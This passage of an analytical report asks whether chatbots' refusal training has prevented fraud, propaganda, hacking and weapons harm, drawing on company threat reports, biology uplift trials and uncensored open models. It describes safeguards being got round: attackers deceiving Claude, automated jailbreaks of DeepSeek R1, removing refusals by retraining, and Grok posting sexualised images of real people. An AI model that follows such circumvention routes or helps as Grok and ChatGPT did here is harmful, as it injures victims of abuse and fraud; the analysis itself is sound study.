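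AI has helped criminals most with producing bulk content, where refusals play little role. Forum users described filling websites with machine-written articles to earn advertising money, running social media bots, and keeping up conversations with the targets of romance scams. One suggested having a chatbot turn the details of local doctors into hundreds of pages of text. No sensible training would stop a model from describing a doctor's practice. These schemes still needed a lot of manual work and often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Some scammers also complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead of to them.

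Trends in reported crime don't help much either. Hughes and colleagues mention a study that found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release than before. But ChatGPT had ethics-based training from the start, so the study compares a period with a trained chatbot to a period with no chatbot. It doesn't show whether the increase would have been larger with an untrained one.

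The researchers do propose one measure, price, that would get closer to the counterfactual. In 2023 a forum member was selling fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each, or 90 for $75. People would be unlikely to pay for these if they could easily make them for free, so the price gives some idea of how high the barrier is. A dollar a picture suggests that it was low in 2023, at least for customers who knew where to look. If the price rose after a company tightened its protections, that would suggest that customers had no equally easy alternative. Prices also depend on competition and computing costs, and this example involves an image generator, but the same idea would work for jailbreaks.

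### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case in which the company could see what a user did after being refused. In mid-October 2025, someone connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user already had a six-part plan, which included spreading hostile comments about her, sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, accusing her of far-right sympathies and stirring up anger about American tariffs.

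ChatGPT refused to advise on it, and the user went quiet. At the end of October the same user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report followed five of the plan's six parts, dropping only the one about spreading good news about Inner Mongolia, and named the hashtags the operators had launched. OpenAI's investigators searched for one hashtag and found it on several websites, attached to cartoons of Takaichi and complaints about tariffs. Some of the cartoons were labelled as AI-generated, but they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

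According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, the campaign probably used Chinese models that the operators ran themselves. OpenAI's written report describes such models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, as part of the wider Chinese operation, but does not say which tools this campaign used. The operators may have replaced ChatGPT with another chatbot, or just carried out the plan they already had.

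The campaign reached hardly anyone. By late November, no video on one YouTube channel using the hashtags had more than four views. The most popular picture on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, had 108 views, and posts on X typically got no response. OpenAI may have missed some of the activity, since the user wrote that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals are a more likely reason for the tiny audience than ChatGPT's refusal, which came before the campaign started.

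This case comes close to showing that ethics-based training prevented harm. A helpful-only model would presumably have given the advice, but the refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and probably less, because some of the accounts date from 27 October. Other evidence in the same report makes it doubtful that ChatGPT would have improved the plan enough to win the campaign a bigger audience. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 from an account with 827. Since the text came from the same source, OpenAI concludes that the size of the account probably mattered more than the writing. The comparison covers only six posts, but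 it fits the pattern of the Chinese operation, whose staff counted over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 of which had more than 300 shares or comments.

Some of the user's other progress reports described much worse things than unseen videos. According to these reports, operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident in the United States, and had spread a false obituary of another, with pictures of a gravestone. Independent reporting had already documented the obituary. ChatGPT had been editing these reports, so although it refused to plan one campaign, it was still helping the organisation behind it with internal writing. Better wording in an internal report probably hurt nobody directly. But the campaign against Takaichi is a poor guide to how much refusals might help when the target is a single frightened person, because one convincing message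 can be enough to do harm.

### Fraud and malware with ChatGPT's help

The same report describes a scam in which ChatGPT did assist with a long chain of tasks. The group, which very likely operated from Cambodia, ran a fake dating service for young men in Indonesia, and at least one user gave his occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. ChatGPT wrote advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Those who clicked reached a chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers then took over on Telegram, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the victims to pay for a series of "missions". ChatGPT also wrote daily reports estimating how much money the scammers could extract from each man in the final stage, which they called the "kill".

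OpenAI first says that the group was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Later, it says more cautiously that the scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though nobody has verified this. One letter to a victim demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or about $1,200 (OpenAI's caption has $12,000, apparently a mistake).

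Innocent-looking requests can hardly explain all of this. Although a translation may reveal little about its purpose, a table of victims with a "kill" value next to each name strongly suggests fraud. The training should have produced more refusals here than it evidently did, and account bans were what cut the group off. It is unclear whether refusals would have spared the victims. Romance scams existed long before chatbots, and OpenAI thinks targeted advertising did much to bring the men in. But the group's Chinese-speaking supervisors, Indonesian-speaking workers and round-the-clock receptionist all depended on a language model at some point. A refusal would have sent the scammers to another model or to paid translators. Either change could have meant fewer victims, but nobody has data on how many fewer.

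OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says the company's models consistently refused plainly malicious requests, such as a Russian-speaking group's requests for exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and for a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types). The group did get help with pieces of code that have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. The operators of another set of accounts, apparently working for Chinese intelligence, used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and repair their tools. Their emails had fewer language errors, and they fixed their tools faster.

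OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given any of these hackers abilities they could not have got from public sources. This weakens the case for the refusals, because the help ChatGPT withheld may not have added much either, since keyloggers are also easy to find. A defender could reply that the refused requests were the more dangerous ones, and that refusals stop hackers who don't know how to assemble the parts themselves. The second point fits the forum study, in which novices struggled even with ordinary code, but it does not apply to the Russian-speaking group, some of whose requests required deep knowledge of Windows.

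The October report also includes OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to check whether something is a scam up to three times as often as others use it for scams, which amounts to millions of checks a month. Some of these people must have kept their money as a result. But this benefit doesn't depend on ethics training, because a helpful-only model could also recognise a fraudulent text message and would answer questions about it.

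### Refusals in the middle of a propaganda campaign

A model can also refuse some requests from an influence operation and fulfil others. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Users in the first group asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, and it refused to write personal attacks on him. But it did write comments for them in the voices of ordinary Americans, complaining that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. Real Americans make the same complaint, so such comments are not objectionable in themselves. They are deceptive because of who posts them, and the text alone gives a model little evidence of that.

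The second group got further. According to OpenAI, users in this group generated large batches of comments that harassed Chinese dissidents and played on antisemitic ideas, such as the claim that Jewish money controls public opinion. So ChatGPT apparently helped to attack some dissidents, though it refused to attack another. When someone in the group wanted a system for monitoring what "key persons" posted online, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing the data but no ideas for collecting it.

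Neither campaign seems to have persuaded anybody. OpenAI put both in the lowest category of the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The refusal to insult Li may have spared him some unpleasant messages, but he is unlikely to have noticed, because a large state operation with its own staff and models was already targeting him.

### Espionage with Claude

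Anthropic's best-known threat report concerns far more capable attackers than those on the forums. In November 2025 the company announced that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to help spy on roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, and said the attackers had got Claude to cooperate by misrepresenting what they were doing.

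Hughes and colleagues point out that, by Anthropic's own account, Claude ran ordinary open-source hacking tools at greater scale rather than inventing anything. They also mention a rebuttal focused on how often the attempts failed. Both points lower the estimate of how much Claude helped. Even so, a spy agency with many targets could benefit considerably from automating work that would otherwise take a team of people.

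The case counts against relying on the training, because the model involved, Claude, had plenty of it. Claude refused more often than any other chatbot in the CCDH's test of violent requests, also in late 2025. The operation ended because Anthropic noticed it and closed the accounts. The attackers did have to deceive the model first, which would not have been necessary with a helpful-only version. It is not known whether this took them an afternoon or several weeks, and the delay may not have mattered to a well-funded group.

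### The second half of 2026

OpenAI's later cases also involve propaganda. On 25 August 2026 it banned accounts behind the "International Burke Institute", a fake Israeli think tank run from Russia. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, the operators used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the institute and to remove phrasing that might identify them as Russian. Few people saw the posts. The operators stole most of the articles on the institute's website, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of work by real academics.

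An operation that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October had far more success. Russian operators set up a research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that local people worked for it without knowing who was behind it. Politicians in several countries apparently responded publicly to the campaign's claims. OpenAI placed the operation in category five of the Breakout Scale, higher than any it had previously disrupted. In a separate Iranian campaign, ChatGPT polished articles and drafted letters to editors for seven invented journalists, and about a dozen real news outlets published nearly 100 of the articles.

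To prevent serious propaganda, refusals would have to stop operations like the Russian one. But much of what its fake institute published was genuine research by employees, as Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that the operators used its AI mainly to write internal reports. Refusing to write those would have inconvenienced managers but done little to stop the propaganda. The operators also used ChatGPT to help forge "leaked" documents. A refusal could have made more difference there, because the forgeries were more central to the deception. Still, people forged documents long before chatbots existed, and the institute owed its credibility to its staff.

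### What companies don't see after a refusal

All these reports come from the companies' own records, which end when a user leaves. A fraudster who gives up after a refusal and one who moves to another chatbot both stop sending messages, so the companies can't tell them apart from these records. OpenAI learned what happened to the plan against Takaichi only because the user came back to have a report edited.

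An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a chatbot refuses 100 propagandists. Thirty give up, and 70 carry on with a different model. Seven of those 70 later return to the first one with paperwork. The company then has a record of seven refused users who went ahead and none who gave up, although 30 did. Its records would look the same if 93 had given up and only those seven had carried on. The Japan case therefore proves that substitution happens, or at least that a refusal can fail to stop a campaign, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

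The selection of cases also biases the evidence. Companies investigate accounts that are active enough to attract attention, so a threat report will never include someone who asks once for help with a blackmail letter, is refused and drops the idea. The training may stop exactly this kind of person. The reports also miss operators who avoid detection, who are the most likely to have got everything they wanted. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and it has a commercial interest in reports that show its models refusing the worst requests and giving nothing new to the criminals they do help.

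Operators' accounts of their own achievements need similar caution. According to CNA, the Russians behind the Latin American institute asked ChatGPT to find incidents they had no part in but could claim credit for. An official might also have claimed false credit in the progress report on Takaichi. Hashtags and cartoons on public websites support the claim that the campaign against her took place, but they can't show whether the operators used another model to plan it.

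Comparing different companies' records can fill some of the gap. In 2024 OpenAI banned an influence operation it called "A2Z", and a report by Anthropic the following year helped OpenAI link the same people to an operation that used Claude. The people behind "Stop News", a Russian campaign that OpenAI had also exposed in 2024, returned to ChatGPT with new accounts. They now used it mainly for text, including scripts for an AI-generated newsreader they had made with another company's product. By August 2025 the campaign's main X account had 172 followers.

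## Has it kept anyone from building a weapon?

Refusals could matter most for chemical and biological weapons, because preventing one attack that would kill thousands would outweigh a great many annoying refusals. Very few people attempt such attacks, so there are no victims to count as there are with fraud. Most of the evidence comes from trials in which volunteers do harmless versions of the work, with or without a model's help.

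### The most a refusal can avert

Refusals can avert at most a model's marginal risk, which for a weapon depends on how much the model's help raises an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the chance is p with the internet alone and u × p with a model, so that u is the uplift. Of the attacks that would succeed with the model's help, a refusal can avert at most

1 − 1/u

With an uplift of 1.4, refusing can prevent at most 29% of the attacks that would have succeeded with the model's help, because the rest would succeed without it. With an uplift of 2, the limit is 50%. The true figure is lower if some refused attackers find another model. When uplift is below 1, because the model misleads its user, refusing improves the attacker's chances.

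This limit applies to a plain refusal and a fixed number of attackers. A chatbot might lead people to start a project they would not have tried alone, and u does not count those attempts. A model that talks someone out of an attack can do better than the limit, since it may stop a person who could have succeeded without AI. The trials measured neither effect.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-stocked laboratory. They got safety training and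 a short course on using language models, but no laboratory instructions, so they had to work out the methods themselves.

The five tasks used low-risk materials and stood in for stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the share of participants who succeeded at each task.

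| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). If one more person with a model had succeeded and one fewer without, the order would have reversed. The largest difference was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded more often and about six days sooner, but even there the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

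The trial had too few successes to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because completion rates were so low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which let each task's results inform the estimates for the others. They estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves more caution than the comparison they had registered in advance.

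If access to a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, refusals could avert at most about 30% of successes. That limit rises to 62% at the top of the range. At the bottom, models make success less likely, so refusing would avert nothing.

The researchers estimated an uplift of 1.3 for the trial's core tasks together, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. But a real weapon needs many more steps than the trial included, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it is not obvious how uplift combines across them. Three independent steps with an uplift of 1.4 each would give an uplift of 2.7 for the whole sequence. However, one step that the model can't help with may stop a novice, no matter how much it helps with the others.

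Forecasters seem to expect something similar. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the trial found an uplift of 5, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. By the formula, refusals could prevent 80% of successes in such a trial but only half of the outbreaks. This is just a forecast, but it is a reminder that laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles.

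The models' mistakes explain part of the disappointing result. They often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, errors that beginners can't easily spot. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues also found that 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to them. The research organisation METR (2026) suggests, in a post by one of the trial's organisers, that such trials may understate what models could do for people who learn to use them well. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial therefore shows how limited the models' help was for novices in mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about experts or today's models.

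### Were the safeguards on?

The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous biology questions. Hong and colleagues do not report removing the models' refusal training, or how often the models refused participants' requests. Most refusals would have been mistakes, since growing cells and assembling DNA are routine work for biology students. If some participants were refused, the uplift would have been somewhat higher without those refusals.

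Any basic laboratory skill the novices gained probably came from the kind of help that an ethics-trained model gives freely. A developer could stop that only by making the model refuse to help biology students too, so no sensible training may be able to prevent that part of the uplift.

An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave some beginners ChatGPT o1 and internet access, and others only internet access. It was too small to produce a significant result. The researchers still thought watching people work with the model was useful, because it showed several points where controls might limit misuse without blocking legitimate work.

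Novices do much better with models when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, some lasting up to 13 hours. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

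One exception was a long virology task, in which participants with models scored 0.53, slightly below the 0.58 of those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' usual advantage was in finding the literature, which was unnecessary here because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, people who already know what to read can more easily replace a model's help. But this result is shaky, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

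In this study the safeguards were on, and they seem to have made little difference. According to Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. The abstract's wording, that participants "reported little difficulty", is stronger than that, because people who don't mention an obstacle may never have met one. Many of the questions came from standard tests of biological knowledge, and a well-trained model should rarely refuse those. Participants could also switch between several companies' models, so a single refusal did little to hold them back.

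Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the safeguards did not stop novices from getting a lot of help with difficult biology. The researchers would have needed a third group with helpful-only models to know how much more help the novices would have got without the training. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a plausible but misleading answer often deters better than a refusal, since the user doesn't realise he should look elsewhere. That might work on a poisoner, but a scientist with a legitimate question would get the same false answer.

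### Trials with models that do not refuse

Testing a model that refuses dangerous requests can underestimate how much it could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI tried to avoid this in a study of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used the model and the internet, and the rest used only the internet. The biologists with access to a model got a research version without the usual guardrails, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024). Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat and did no laboratory work.

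OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 without guardrails gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. On a ten-point scale, biologists' scores rose by an average of 0.88 and students' by 0.25. The forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* overstated this result, which doesn't show that there was no effect. But if GPT-4 without guardrails helped its users so little, training GPT-4 to refuse can't have prevented many biological attacks in 2023 or early 2024.

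This had changed by June 2026, when Anthropic published its system card, a report on capabilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5. The company concluded that the model could probably speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Even the early helpful-only version that Anthropic used in its uplift trials sometimes seemed inclined to refuse or hold back on harmful biology tasks, though the company thinks this did not affect its conclusions.

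In the chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet. Outside experts graded their plans. Anthropic describes the uplift over the internet group as significant, though most ratings were moderate, meaning that the model made up for some missing expertise. The plans looked plausible but faced practical problems the model could not solve. It made arithmetic errors and stated invented quantities as confidently as real ones. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually able or lazy chemist could change the result a lot.

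Anthropic's earlier trial of Mythos Preview, the model's predecessor, had a larger sample of 33 participants, including biologists with doctorates. Participants with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on their plans for a biological catastrophe, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. A written plan's score can't be converted into a chance of success, so these scores can't be used in the formula for the limit. But they suggest that models now help experts more than GPT-4 could.

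The most striking result came from a harmless exercise about protecting rice from an engineered disease. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them experts on plant disease, with specialists in using language models. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease expert outperformed all the pairs that had one. Graders estimated that each pair's 16 hours of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no pair worked without the model to test that estimate.

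Anthropic used the finished Mythos 5 for this exercise, with all its ethics-based training, because nobody expected it to refuse to protect a crop. The training therefore doesn't limit this kind of help, and it probably shouldn't. But a model that can do a plant pathologist's work on a defensive project could also help someone with worse intentions, if they can make their requests look equally innocent.

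Anthropic dealt with this through other safeguards. It sold the model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that detect requests for advanced biology and pass them to an older, less capable model. Only approved users could get the full biological capabilities. The company also treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, though it says it can't be sure. In response, it lists filters, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for finding weaknesses, monitoring, quick repairs and security against theft, but it doesn't list the model's training to refuse.

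The training may still stop some requests that slip past the filters. But Anthropic says it did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final model, so the system card doesn't show how much of the uplift the training removes. Anthropic also thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. With the weights, it would have the model without the filters and could remove the refusals by further training.

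How much harm training could prevent depends on the model and the attacker. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons, but it is less certain about people who already have expertise. It did not find that Mythos 5 could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

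It is sensible to treat a model as dangerous without being sure that it is, but doing so reduces the incentive to measure the danger. In an outside review of the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR explains that Anthropic already assumes several of its models can help people with basic training, and so concentrates its tests on experts. We may therefore learn less about novices just as the models become good enough to help them.

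### What a few quiet years show

No mass killing with a chemical or biological weapon is publicly known to have involved a chatbot's help. Such attacks were rare long before chatbots, so defenders of the training can cite this record only as weak evidence that it prevented one. The best-known cases are the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which killed more than a dozen people, and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

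If attacks happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is

e^(−r × t)

Suppose, for illustration, that there would be one attack every 30 years without AI, and that models without the training would raise the rate by a factor of 1.4. If the training is useless, the rate stays at that higher level and the chance of four years without an attack is 83%. If the training is perfect, the rate returns to one in 30 years and the chance is 88%. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should now put the chance that the training works at 51%. It would take about 220 years without an attack to reach 95%.

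With an uplift of 2, four years without an attack would raise the figure to 53%, and reaching 95% would take 88 such years. Even four years overstates the relevant period. ChatGPT is nearly four years old, but for much of that time the models could offer little help to someone building a weapon, and Mythos 5 has been public only since June. Someone who got useful help this summer might not be ready to attack for months or years.

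The absence of attacks would be much stronger evidence that the training works if attacks would otherwise have been frequent. Suppose that untrained models would have added one attack a year. Someone who initially gave the training a 50% chance of working should then raise that to 98% after four years without an attack. But anyone who accepts this argument has to explain where those attackers would have come from, and the trials make that hard. In mid-2025, about one novice in twenty completed three simplified core tasks with a model's help, in a laboratory equipped for them. A lack of willing and able attackers explains the absence of attacks just as well as effective refusals do.

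The absence of attacks doesn't show that the training is worthless either. In the example with an uplift of 1.4, perfect training prevents an average of 0.05 attacks in four years. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, that is about 530 deaths averted on average, even though the most likely number of attacks prevented is zero. This could easily justify the training, but the argument would depend on estimates of uplift and of how many people try, and hardly at all on the absence of attacks so far.

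### Looking for refused attackers

Police and court records could in principle help show whether a refusal stopped a particular person, because investigators often recover a suspect's chatbot conversations. But these records more readily provide examples of people who got answers. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier who had blown up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel on New Year's Day, had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. He shot himself, and the explosion injured seven people. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity.

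If that is accurate, the training led to a warning that didn't stop him, and he might just have used a search engine after a refusal. He was also a trained soldier attempting something much simpler than a biological weapon. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI went further than a refusal and banned the future attacker's account, but she opened another. We can't tell from either case how many people gave up.

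Like the companies' threat reports, court records are bound to miss most people who give up after a model refuses to help, because they have usually done nothing that would attract police attention. Someone who keeps going may end up in court, and the records will then show that he got around the refusal. A search of court files would therefore turn up far more failed refusals than successful ones, even if most refusals succeeded.

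Investigators are most likely to find a case where training kept someone from building a weapon among people arrested while preparing to build one. If a man had bought materials, asked several models for the one step he was missing, got only refusals and then spent months failing to work it out, his chat logs and notes would be strong evidence that the refusals had hindered him. Investigators would still have to check whether a helpful-only model would have answered correctly, and whether the refusals came from training or a filter.

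## What happened where models lacked the training?

Some developers have published models that were never trained to refuse, and hobbyists have removed the refusals from thousands of others. The people who use these models form a rough control group. If ethics-based training prevents much harm, models without it should cause more harm per user. The comparison is imperfect because nobody assigned the users at random, and these models have usually been weaker and harder to run than the leading chatbots.

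### Predicted and recorded harm, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a base model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media, so it published the smallest of four versions first and took nine months to release the rest. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI monitored public forums in the meantime and saw people discussing misuse, mainly because of the press coverage. They seemed to understand little of the technology, and the talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no direct misuse. Some people had talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but there was no sign that anyone had written code for it.

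OpenAI did not see the predicted harm, but Solaiman and colleagues point out that public forums reveal little about governments or organised criminals. GPT-2 also needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages. Solaiman and colleagues thought the danger would grow once somebody built an interface simple enough for unskilled people, as had already happened with software for faking videos.

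In 2021 the volunteer group EleutherAI released GPT-J, which was about four times the size of the largest GPT-2 and, like it, would continue any text. A year later the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained it on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and used it to post thousands of messages there. The board was already full of offensive posts, and these added more. Criminals later advertised a chatbot said to run on GPT-J. The Chai character in the Belgian suicide case also ran on it. That suicide is the most serious harm anyone has linked to the model, whereas the warnings had mostly been about propaganda and spam.

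Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on 4chan. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta warning of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. All of these continued, but no large campaign is publicly known to have depended on the leaked weights. Hobbyists used LLaMA to build chatbots. Some made what they called "uncensored" versions by deleting every refusal from a set of sample conversations and training the model on the rest.

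DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, came much closer to the best American models of its time. It had some safety training, but when researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on it with an automated jailbreaking method, it blocked none. The recorded harm is again modest. Forum users liked R1's leniency, and OpenAI lists DeepSeek's models among the tools of a Chinese influence operation, but nobody has shown that the leniency made the operation more harmful.

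### The sceptic's argument

For years, anyone ChatGPT refused has been able to turn to an uncensored model instead. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counts 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all. The number of new ones per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. If refusals were preventing a large increase in fraud, hacking and violence, these models should have allowed some of that increase to happen, and it ought to be visible by now.

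A sceptic can add that the control group is, if anything, biased towards finding harm. People whom mainstream chatbots refuse have the most reason to download an uncensored model, so its users should include an unusually large share of swindlers and stalkers. If even they do little traceable damage with it, the chance that a model's help leads to harm must be tiny, and refusals prevent almost nothing, whether or not refused users find a substitute. The fact that most people never bother with uncensored models doesn't help the defender much, because low interest in a free tool suggests low demand for what it offers.

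Research on criminal forums gives this some support. Hughes and colleagues think people have overstated the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors, partly because newcomers learn to hack from one another and value the company as much as the knowledge. A chatbot that will explain anything replaces only part of what they get from each other.

### Would anyone have noticed?

If one download in 100,000 led to a fraud that would not otherwise have happened, there would be about 1,800 extra frauds worldwide over roughly two years. The FBI alone received some 860,000 complaints about internet crime in 2024, so the increase would not be visible in the statistics. A mass poisoning would be noticed. The lack of visible harm is therefore decent evidence that uncensored models have caused no major disaster, but poor evidence about everyday crime.

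The 179 million downloads also overstate the number of users, since automated systems download the same model repeatedly. The ten most popular models account for at least 14% of the total, since the tenth had 2.6 million downloads. The tenth, StarChat-β, is a programming assistant, and most of the people who downloaded it presumably wanted help with programming.

Harm from these models is also unusually hard to trace. OpenAI could describe the Cambodian dating scam because it had the scammers' conversations, but a model running on someone's own laptop sends no records to anyone. Victims may be just as hard to find. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made sexual images on 4chan, earlier research overlooked victims who are not famous because they are scattered, the pictures of them do not spread far, and the public takes little notice.

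Many of the modified models are very new. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. A free program released in late 2025 made it possible to remove refusals with a single command, and output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. At those rates, over 40% of the originals were less than five months old when the count ended. Chinese models, chiefly Alibaba's Qwen, were the base for 1% of new uploads in early 2024 and 55% by the spring of 2025.

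10a Labs also looked for programs built on these models and found 1,643 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for good or harm, and the largest group was general chatbots. These figures count the programs available, many of which may have hardly any users. All the programs together had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a "like", an average of only about seven each.

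New programs appeared at about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140–188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the large increase in new models, while Ollama, a tool for downloading and running models, was making them much easier to install. Developers seem to have responded more to convenience than to the number of models available. If so, counting the years since the first uncensored model appeared overstates how long most people have had a practical way to use one.

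Capability also matters. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child sexual abuse imagery, estimated that open models were several months behind commercial ones and said that experts saw the gap narrowing. But the best open models are too large for most home computers. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop but much less capable than the best open models. Some companies now run uncensored models for their customers, who then don't need powerful hardware of their own. One of these companies, Venice.ai, commissioned a model that reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests.

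If an uncensored model of 2023 was too weak to help a criminal, as some defenders of refusal training argue, then a commercial chatbot of similar ability was also too weak, and training it to refuse can't have prevented much. Refusals could still matter for the strongest models, now or soon, but the argument considerably weakens the claim that they have already prevented harm.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

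Sceptics have more trouble explaining what happened on the social network X around New Year 2026, when an image generator complied with harmful requests. The episode provides evidence about how people behave when a popular product does this, but it doesn't test whether teaching a language model to refuse works, because the safeguards on image generators are mostly not RLHF. Companies instead filter requests and finished pictures, keep certain material out of the training data, and restrict who may use which features.

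In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. They estimate that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women, based on an analysis of 525,000 of the images by two AI models, with some checking by hand.

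The CCDH, which had tested the ten chatbots on violent requests, included men and children in its count. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, which scales up to about three million sexualised images.

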